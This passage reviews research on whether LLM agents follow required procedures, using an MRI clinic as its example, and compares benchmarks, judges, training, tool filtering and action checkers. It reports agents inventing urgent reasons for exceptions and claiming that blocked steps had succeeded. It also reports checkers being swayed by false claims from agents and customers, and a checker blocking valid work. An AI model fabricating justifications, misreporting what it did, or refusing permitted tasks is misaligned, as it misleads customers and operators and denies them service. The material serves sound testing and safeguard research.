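The researchers also tried letting GPT-5.4 submit its own drafts. Only 0.8% of its runs passed on both outcome and process under the original scoring, which included rules against the agent submitting anything. When the researchers removed the checks specific to direct submission and rescored the same conversations, 18.3% passed. A process score is limited by the rules it checks, so anyone comparing two scores needs to know whether they used the same rules.

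### Getting the checks right

People wrote most of these rules by hand, which takes time and limits how many procedures a test can cover. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates the rules from written manuals, some more than 50 pages long. Its 285 tasks cover six fields.

A language model writes the checks and may get them wrong. To catch mistakes, a model also writes a separate description of the procedure, stating what each action requires and changes. A program called a *solver* then searches for short sequences of tool calls for which the checks and the description give different results.

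For the MRI clinic, the checks might require only a completed screening before a booking, while the separate description also requires a referral. The solver would find the sequence "complete screening, book slot", which passes the checks but violates the description, so either the checks are too loose or the description is too strict. The system revises them until they agree, and asks for human help only if it can't resolve the conflict. The two can agree and still be wrong, because both could contain the same misreading of an ambiguous manual.

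Developers also need to detect skipped steps in conversations that didn't come from a test. They might use a program or a language model to read an assistant's conversations and flag the ones with skipped steps. To find out what such a detector misses, they need conversations in which they already know where the assistant went wrong.

DialFork is a collection of conversations, and in some of them Burdisso and colleagues deliberately made the assistant depart from a procedure. People who knew which departure to look for found it in 91% of the altered conversations. When the researchers described a departure they hadn't added, people reported seeing it in 8% of the normal conversations.

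A detector might do worse without hints, because finding an unknown fault is harder than looking for a known one. Timing can also be difficult, because the departure sometimes took a turn or two to appear, for instance when the right and wrong procedures both began by identifying the customer. In 96% of cases, the visible departure began at or after the point where the researchers had introduced it. A slightly late flag would still be useful for review, but it would come too late to stop a booking.

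### Whether the tests include premature requests

A test can check order very carefully without including many requests like "Book me in for Thursday" from an unscreened patient. The tests vary a good deal:

| Test | Requests for a blocked step |
|---|---|
| SOPBench | Many, mixed with requests that could never succeed |
| JourneyBench | Not deliberately; the customer follows a valid path |
| SAGE | No separate category, though some customers have complications such as an unpaid bill |
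| CXBench | No separate category; the customer states a goal and the agent has to add the required steps |
| FlowAgent's test | Yes, but combined with other departures in the results |
| Zhang and colleagues' projects | Two in every project |

Of the four tests that examine the path of a customer-service conversation, only SOPBench systematically includes actions whose conditions aren't met. Some of these requests are premature, such as booking a driving test before passing the knowledge test. Others may never be possible, such as transferring more money than the customer has. An agent can correctly refuse both kinds, but a customer who asks too early also needs to know which step comes next. SOPBench doesn't report the two kinds separately.

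In CXBench's tasks, the customer asks for the final result in her first message, as most people do when they talk to a business. This is similar to a premature request. But the researchers didn't compare it with a version in which the customer asked for each step in turn, so their results can't show whether asking for the last step makes agents skip the earlier ones.

None of the four has a version in which the same customer, with the same records, says "now that the screening is out of the way". Comparing such a version with the original would directly measure the effect of implying that a step is already done. The stated rules would also have to be identical in both versions, since OverEager-Gen found that a sentence about permitted scope can change behaviour considerably.

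### Whether simulated customers are too orderly

In nearly all these tests, a language model plays the customer. Developers usually train such models to be assistants, so the simulated customer may also act like one, answering the question asked, giving complete details and accepting correction. A real patient might ignore a question about implants, ask about parking and then write "so is that Thursday sorted?"

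Their instructions can make simulated customers even more orderly. JourneyBench gives its customer a path to follow, and she can't stray far from it because the test depends on that path. CXBench's customer confirms a draft if its details match her own facts. She can't see the agent's tool calls, and her decision doesn't depend on whether the agent followed the procedure.

*Beyond IVR* includes a check on how realistic its simulated conversations are. A language model scored them with the questions that contact centres use to review real conversations, and they got 84%, similar to real ones. The questions included whether the agent was empathetic and clear and whether it resolved the request, so conversations could score well even if the customers never asked for anything out of order.

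The simulated customers also made mistakes. Some invented details that weren't in their instructions, and some ended the conversation before the agent had finished the procedure. An agent can lose marks for either, so a failed conversation doesn't always mean the agent did something wrong.

There is better evidence that the choice of customer matters. Xie and colleagues' rewritten telecom customer, for instance, hurt GPT-5.4 far more when one model played the part than when others did. In early tests of SOPBench's healthcare tasks, Li and colleagues replaced the single opening request with a customer who kept trying to persuade the agent to break the rules:

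| Model | Single request | Persistent customer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.1% | 17.1% |

These models are old, and current ones may resist better, but the size of the drop shows how much a score can depend on the customer's behaviour. Persistent rule-breakers also aren't typical. Most patients who ask for Thursday too early aren't trying to avoid the screening and would gladly answer the questions if the assistant asked.

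Tests with a polite, orderly simulated customer probably underestimate how often assistants skip steps, while tests with one designed to cause trouble overestimate it. For a more realistic estimate, a clinic could count how often patients ask for things too early in a sample of its real conversations, then have its simulated patients do so at the same rate.

### Whether a language model can judge order

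Anand and colleagues justify their method partly by arguing that language models are unreliable judges of strict order, preconditions and forbidden actions in long logs. Neither SAGE nor CXBench tests this claim directly, because both use programs to work out the required order. The claim is plausible, though, given how often agents misread the state of their own tasks.

CXBench gives some idea of how reliable a model judge can be in general. An expert reviewed 120 conversations and found that the agent had followed the procedure in 27. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 33, including 23 of those 27. It therefore wrongly passed ten conversations and wrongly failed four, an accuracy of 88%. These results suggest the judge was somewhat lenient, so an overly harsh judge is unlikely to explain the benchmark's high rate of false passes.

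However, the researchers had used these conversations to improve the judge's instructions, so the judge may do worse on new ones. The expert specialised in software engineering, not banking law. When GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the overall verdict stayed the same in 92% of 720 conversations. That shows consistency more than accuracy, since two models from the same company could easily make the same mistake. The agreement is also higher because the fixed rules failed some conversations whatever the judge decided.

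A program can detect most skipped steps from the logs, without using a model to judge them. If a clinic's assistant must screen patients before booking, the program can compare when the booking function ran with when the screening record changed to "completed". Steps that consist only of words are harder to check. If the assistant must also warn patients about metal jewellery before booking, there may be no tool call that records the warning, and the assistant could word it in hundreds of ways.

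In such cases, a developer can have a model mark the message that contains the warning and a program check that this message comes before the booking. CXBench's judge already has to give the log position of the event that supports each of its findings.

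## Ways to keep assistants to the required order

A clinic that finds its assistant booking unscreened patients can change what it tells the model, how it trains the model, which tools it offers, or what has to happen before a tool call takes effect. Each remedy relies on something different:

| Remedy | What it relies on | How the MRI booking could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the model following them | The assistant overlooks the sentence about the screening |
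| Training | the habit carrying over to this clinic's procedure | It has learned to wait for missing details, but not for a screening |
| Fewer tools | a correct list of what each tool requires, and a correct record | Someone marked the screening as done by mistake |
| A check before each action | correct rules and a correct record | The rules make no allowance for a patient whose doctor has waived the screening |

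All four leave the conversation to the model, unlike the older systems in which a program held the whole procedure.

### Instructions

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest remedy, and a specific instruction can work well. In Zhang and colleagues' projects, a line about the user's current request prevented more errors than a checklist did, but a gate prevented the most.

General advice to be careful is less dependable. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, gave five small open models mathematics problems one piece at a time, as Laban and colleagues had done. In one condition, the system prompt told the model not to answer until the user had stated every value it needed. In another, the researchers retrained the model. These are the percentages of correct answers:

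| Model | Everything in one message | In pieces | In pieces, told to wait | In pieces, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 29.4 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 31.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 54.1 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 61.3 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 |

The instruction helped the two largest models by about seven points each and made the other three worse. The smaller models may have kept waiting after they had all the information. Even without the instruction, Llama 3.1 8B never attempted an answer in 22% of conversations, although the user had supplied everything it needed.

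A developer can also tell the model to review its own actions. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had GPT-5.4 review each change to an airline booking against the policy and a checklist before making it. The model passed 25 of 50 tasks on all four attempts, compared with 23 without the review. It passed 29 when a separate call to the same model did the review.

### Training a model to wait

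*Found in Conversation* trains models in two stages. In the first, the model learns from sample conversations in which the assistant puts off answering, or asks for a particular missing detail, until it has all the information. A second model kept only the questions that asked for something both missing and necessary. This stage alone raised Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 55.6%, but models trained this way tended to wait too long to answer.

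The second stage takes advantage of the fact that the same model does well when it gets everything at once. One copy, the teacher, sees the whole problem in a single message. Another, the student, sees it in pieces, along with its own earlier replies. Both then predict the same final answer, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's by reducing

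L = (1/|Y|) Σ D(pₜ, qₜ), summed over the positions t in Y.

Y is the set of positions in the final answer, and pₜ and qₜ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible token at position t. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Both copies have the same facts, so the difference between them comes from how each copy received them.

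After both stages, Llama 3.1 8B did as well when it received a problem in pieces as it originally had when it received the whole problem at once. The share of conversations in which it never attempted an answer also fell, from 22.2% to 3.3%, so a model can learn to wait without getting stuck. But the smallest model got worse at problems that arrived in one message as a list of facts. Its accuracy on them dropped from 60.2% to 52.6%, while the other four models lost at most 4.4 points.

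Chen and colleagues then gave the models a little more training on tool calls, using only the final message of each conversation. Llama 3.1 8B's score on tool calls requested in pieces rose from 45.0% to 84.9%. Since this training didn't cover the earlier messages, the habit of waiting seems to have carried over from mathematics. But some of the gain came only from better formatting. Phi-4 finished at 89.0%, well above its original 67.3% on complete requests, because it had often broken the strict format for tool calls before.

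A model that has learned to wait for missing details could still skip a required step. "Book me in for Thursday" may give it every detail that the booking function needs, so it would also have to learn to check for the screening before booking the slot.

In *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) trained a model on whole procedures instead. They work for Amity, an AI company in Bangkok, and their agent phones people in Thailand about unpaid debts. Thai law forbids collectors from revealing a debt to unrelated people, so the agent has to confirm who has answered before it mentions the debt. Each creditor adds its own steps and revises them, and Amity wanted a model that could follow a new creditor's procedure without retraining.

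The researchers generated 297 procedures from seven originals by changing details such as tool names, identity checks and the number of times the agent may ask for payment. They then trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 2,506 simulated calls. The agent speaks by choosing numbered sentences from a client-approved list, and the researchers reshuffled the numbers for every call so that the model couldn't memorise them. They kept an eighth family of procedures out of the training.

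On a procedure from that eighth family, the model passed 18 of 21 test calls, up from 8 before training. On three new procedures from families it had trained on, it passed all 22 calls, up from 7. Across all 43 calls, the trained model passed 40, and an untrained model three times its size passed 37. Training therefore made the small model roughly as capable as the larger one, which is useful to clients who must run the model on their own hardware.

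The study is weaker evidence that a model can learn to follow the required order in some procedures and then do so in others. Most of the improvement came from calling the required tools and recording the correct result at the end of the call. The untrained model sometimes left out a required statement but never made one out of order, so training had no ordering errors to correct. The customers also followed fixed scripts, so the study didn't test how the model would respond to a debtor who tried to hurry it along.

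### Showing the model fewer tools

A model can't book a slot early if it has no booking tool. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, propose a method called *causal minimal tool filtering*, in which software chooses the tools the model can see at each step. A developer lists what every tool needs and what it produces. For the MRI clinic, part of the list might be:

| Tool | Needs | Produces |
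|---|---|---|
| Send directions to the clinic | nothing | directions sent |
| Ask the screening questions | nothing | completed screening |
| Book a slot | referral, completed screening, day | booking |
| Send preparation instructions | booking | instructions sent |

When a patient with a referral writes "Book me in for Thursday", the software starts from what it has (a referral and a day) and what she wants (a booking). It then searches for the shortest sequence of tools that connects them:

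1. The booking tool isn't usable yet because there is no completed screening. The directions and the screening questions are both usable.
2. Sending directions would bring a booking no closer. Asking the questions would produce a completed screening, after which the booking tool would be usable.
3. The shortest sequence is therefore to screen her and then book. The model sees only the screening tool.
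4. Once she has finished, the software adds the completed screening to its record and searches again. A booking is now one step away, so the model sees only the booking tool.

In the paper's notation, s is the set of things already known or done, g is the goal, and each tool has a set of needs R and a set of effects E. A tool is usable if R ⊆ s. Using it changes s to s ∪ E, and the task is complete when g ⊆ s.

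Suresh Babu and Iyer compared this method with several others on 102 calendar, email and file tasks. They used 100 invented tools and four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.

| Tools the model could see | Average number | Tasks completed | Premature actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 83% | 0.03 |
| Every usable tool | 5.7 | 65% | 0.00 |
| Every tool in the shortest sequence | 1.9 | 99% | 0.01 |
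| Only the next tool in that sequence | 1 | 99% | 0.00 |

Premature actions were rare even when the model could see all 100 tools, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method prevents them. The method's main benefits were that models chose fewer wrong tools (0.01 per task instead of 1.25) and processed about 90% less text. A model that sees only one tool has almost nothing to decide, so the 99% mostly reflects the software's choices. The researchers also supplied the correct goal and starting state for each task, which a real clinic would have to work out from the conversation.

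The clinic's list should require a *passed* screening before the booking tool can be used, because a patient whose answers rule out a scan has also "completed" the screening. In the formula, s can only grow, but if a patient later remembers a cochlear implant, the software would need to remove her screening from the record. It would be more dangerous to give the assistant a tool for recording waivers that count as passed screenings, because the route through the waiver would be just as short as the route through the questions. The method allows developers to penalise risky tools, but leaving this one out would be safer.

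Tight control like this can also frustrate a patient who changes her mind. If she asks halfway through the screening to cancel a different appointment, the model has no tool for it until the software recognises the new goal. Suresh Babu and Iyer suggest adding a few recovery tools when the software is unsure of the state or an action fails.

### Checking each action against written rules

Software can instead leave the tools visible to the model and check each tool call before it runs. In the debt-collection system, for instance, the agent can look up an account only after the caller has confirmed their name, must look it up before stating the balance, and can look it up only once per phone call.

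FlowAgent, from Shi, Cai and colleagues, applies such checks to a whole workflow. The developer writes the procedure in a language that mixes prose and code, and controllers reject any tool call whose preconditions are unmet. The model can still answer questions that fall outside the procedure. In their tests, these checks improved GPT-4o's performance with customers who strayed from the expected order, but it still did much worse than with customers who followed that order.

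A refusal alone can leave an agent stuck. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, found that agents under other safeguards often repeated a blocked call over and over. MENTOR also points the agent towards the next permitted step. A language model first translates the written manual into *linear temporal logic*, a notation for rules about the order of events. Two rules for the clinic might be:

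- ¬booked W screened
- F booked

W stands for "weak until", so the first rule forbids a booking until the patient has been screened. This is the precedence rule in another notation, and an assistant that did nothing would satisfy it. F stands for "eventually", so the second rule requires the requested booking to succeed at some point.

Before each call, MENTOR checks whether it would break a rule or make breaking one later unavoidable. If so, MENTOR blocks the call, cites the rule and suggests a permitted call, such as the missing step. If the call is allowed but duties remain open, it adds a reminder to the result. It also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished while a duty is open, unless the agent reaches a limit on the number of calls.

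At a real clinic, the assistant would sometimes have no permitted way to follow the second rule, because a patient with an unsafe implant can't have the scan. The rule should accept either a booking or a recorded decision not to book.

MENTOR can also stop an agent from making up a reason for an exception. In one set of travel rules, the agent may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seats are left. Agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason. Under MENTOR, a separate model reads the original request and records whether it includes an urgent reason, regardless of what the agent claims.

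Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent passed a task in all five attempts. On airline tasks, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini from 34% to 61% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 55% to 64%. On retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 21% to 40%, but Haiku rose only from 23% to 26%, well within the margin of error. On banking tasks from the first version of SOPBench, Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76% and Qwen3.6 from 82% to 90%. Weaker models gained the most. The score combines following the manual with finishing the task, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from preventing violations and how much from completing tasks that would otherwise have failed.

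The agents in these tests worked from a written task and didn't talk to customers. MENTOR examines only tool calls and, according to the paper, doesn't apply where the agent has to interact with people. An MRI assistant would therefore need another way to check its conversation with the patient.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also uses temporal logic. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues describe it as a check on logs of an agent's actions, and Elkoussy and Perez present it as a framework for measuring, enforcing and training compliance. A program could use the clinic's screening rule to score past conversations, block a booking before it happens, or reward a model during training. If the rule were wrong, the mistake would affect all three uses, and the scores might not reveal it.

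### Checking what people said

Many rules depend on the conversation. Kang and colleagues divided τ²-Bench's airline policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 of them depended on what someone had said or on an earlier lookup. For example, the agent must show the customer the details of a change and get their agreement before making it.

A check that sees only the tool call can't enforce such a rule. Suppose one patient has agreed to Thursday and another has only asked whether Thursday is free, and the assistant makes the same booking call for both. The check has to treat the two calls alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Kang and colleagues prove a general version. If a check estimates the chance that a call is allowed, and its error is the square of how far off it is, then ignoring the history adds an average error of at least

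E[Var(p(H, A) | A)].

A is the call, H is the history before it, and p(H, A) is the chance that the call is allowed given both. The extra error is zero only if the history makes no difference.

PolicyGuard uses a second model to check that history before the agent changes anything. This model receives the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool the agent is calling. It marks each requirement as met or unmet, then either allows the call or blocks it and returns instructions for the next step. It doesn't check lookups, because they change nothing.

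The researchers tested it on 50 airline tasks. They counted a task as passed only if the agent got it right on all four attempts. Each agent's checker was the same model as the agent.

| Agent | All tasks, without and with the checker | Tasks it should refuse | Tasks it should carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% → 58% | 75% → 100% | 19% → 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 96% → 100% | 50% → 58% |
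| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 75% → 100% | 23% → 23% |

Most of PolicyGuard's gain came from proper refusals, and the agents completed at least as many permitted tasks as before. By contrast, ToolGuard, an older safeguard that can look up records but can't read the conversation, cut Claude's success on permitted tasks from 50% to 19%. PolicyGuard's overall gain was only about one percentage point in each of the retail and telecom task sets.

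The checker reduced skipped steps but didn't eliminate them. On the airline tasks that called for action, GPT-5.4 skipped a required lookup before 33.8% of its changes without the checker and 29.1% with it. Claude's rate fell much more, from 14.7% to 4.2%. The checks added an average of 13 seconds per task for GPT-5.4 and 45 seconds for Gemini. A smaller checker removed nearly all of GPT-5.4's delay but halved the model's overall gain.

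Kang and colleagues also tested customers who lied, using the 24 tasks that GPT-5.4 should refuse:

| What the customer claimed | Tasks passed without the checker | Tasks passed with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | 18 | 24 |
| To have completed verification and other steps earlier | 17 | 23 |
| That a supervisor had already approved the request | 18 | 21 |

The false claims made little difference to the agent working alone, which already failed about a quarter of these tasks. They made the checker slightly less reliable, but it still helped. Its instructions are to rely on values that a tool has confirmed, not on what the customer claims.

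But the checker sometimes accepted the agent's false claims. In one case, the agent said a gift card would cover a fare difference, and in another, that a certain flight existed. The airline's booking system rejected both changes. If the clinic's assistant wrote "Your screening is complete" without verifying it, a checker could mistake that sentence for evidence, and the clinic's booking function might not reject the booking.

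Kang and colleagues suggest letting the checker look up records itself. That would catch an assistant that had misread the screening record, but it wouldn't help a patient whose paper form nobody had entered. The clinic needs a staff member to find such forms, because a checker can only look up what is in the record.

### Wrong rules and real exceptions

A checker can block correct work. In one PolicyGuard test, a customer wrote that she confirmed the changes and the payment and asked the agent to go ahead. The checker, Gemini, rejected this because she hadn't used the word "yes". In another, it required the agent to offer travel insurance again, with the price and benefits, to a customer who had already declined it. The agent had passed both tasks on all four attempts without the checker, but with it passed the first task once and the second twice.

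Some of this strictness came from the checklist, which a language model had written. Kang and colleagues compared it with the airline's policy and found that it fully covered 34 of the 43 requirements, partly covered eight and left one out. The checklist also allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four. The checker receives the original policy as well, which limits the effect of these errors but doesn't guarantee that it will detect a conflict.

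Rules written as data can be wrong too. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues audited the specifications that had produced their agent's instructions, training calls and tests, and found 11 defects. In about 1% of the generated calls, one defect caused the agent to reveal a balance to someone whose identity it hadn't confirmed, which Thai law forbids. The tests missed three defects because they came from the same faulty specifications. One of the three defects recorded a customer's silence as a successful call. An independent reviewer working from the law rather than the specification would have a better chance of finding such mistakes.

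The opposite problem is a rule that is correct for most patients but wrong for one. If a radiologist has waived a patient's screening but the software can't record waivers, the gate will block the patient every time. The clinic can let the radiologist enter the waiver and have the gate accept either a waiver or a passed screening. For unforeseen exceptions, the assistant should be able to pass the request to someone with the authority to decide.

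The clinic also doesn't need a gate on every step. An instruction is enough when the order is only customary, because a mistake does no harm and a refusal would annoy people. A gate makes more sense for the booking, where the assistant's mistake could make another patient lose the slot.

### What the patient hears after a refusal

Blocking an action doesn't stop the assistant from saying it happened. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents often wrote as if a refused step had gone through. Neither MENTOR nor PolicyGuard would reliably catch this. MENTOR can stop an agent from closing a task, but it doesn't examine what the agent writes. PolicyGuard checks a promise only if the agent also tries to act on it.

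The debt-collection system comes closer to a solution, because its agent can use only approved sentences and the procedure specifies which ones belong at each point. A clinic could make "You're booked for Thursday" available only after the booking function has returned a confirmation. But this greatly limits what the agent can say. One of the company's typical procedures has 57 approved entries, and probably none of them would answer a patient's unusual question about her implant.

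A clinic could restrict only the most important sentences. The model would write its own replies to questions about parking or implants, and the booking system would send every confirmation. The model might still wrongly tell a patient that she was booked, so the clinic would also need to tell patients that an appointment isn't final until the confirmation arrives.
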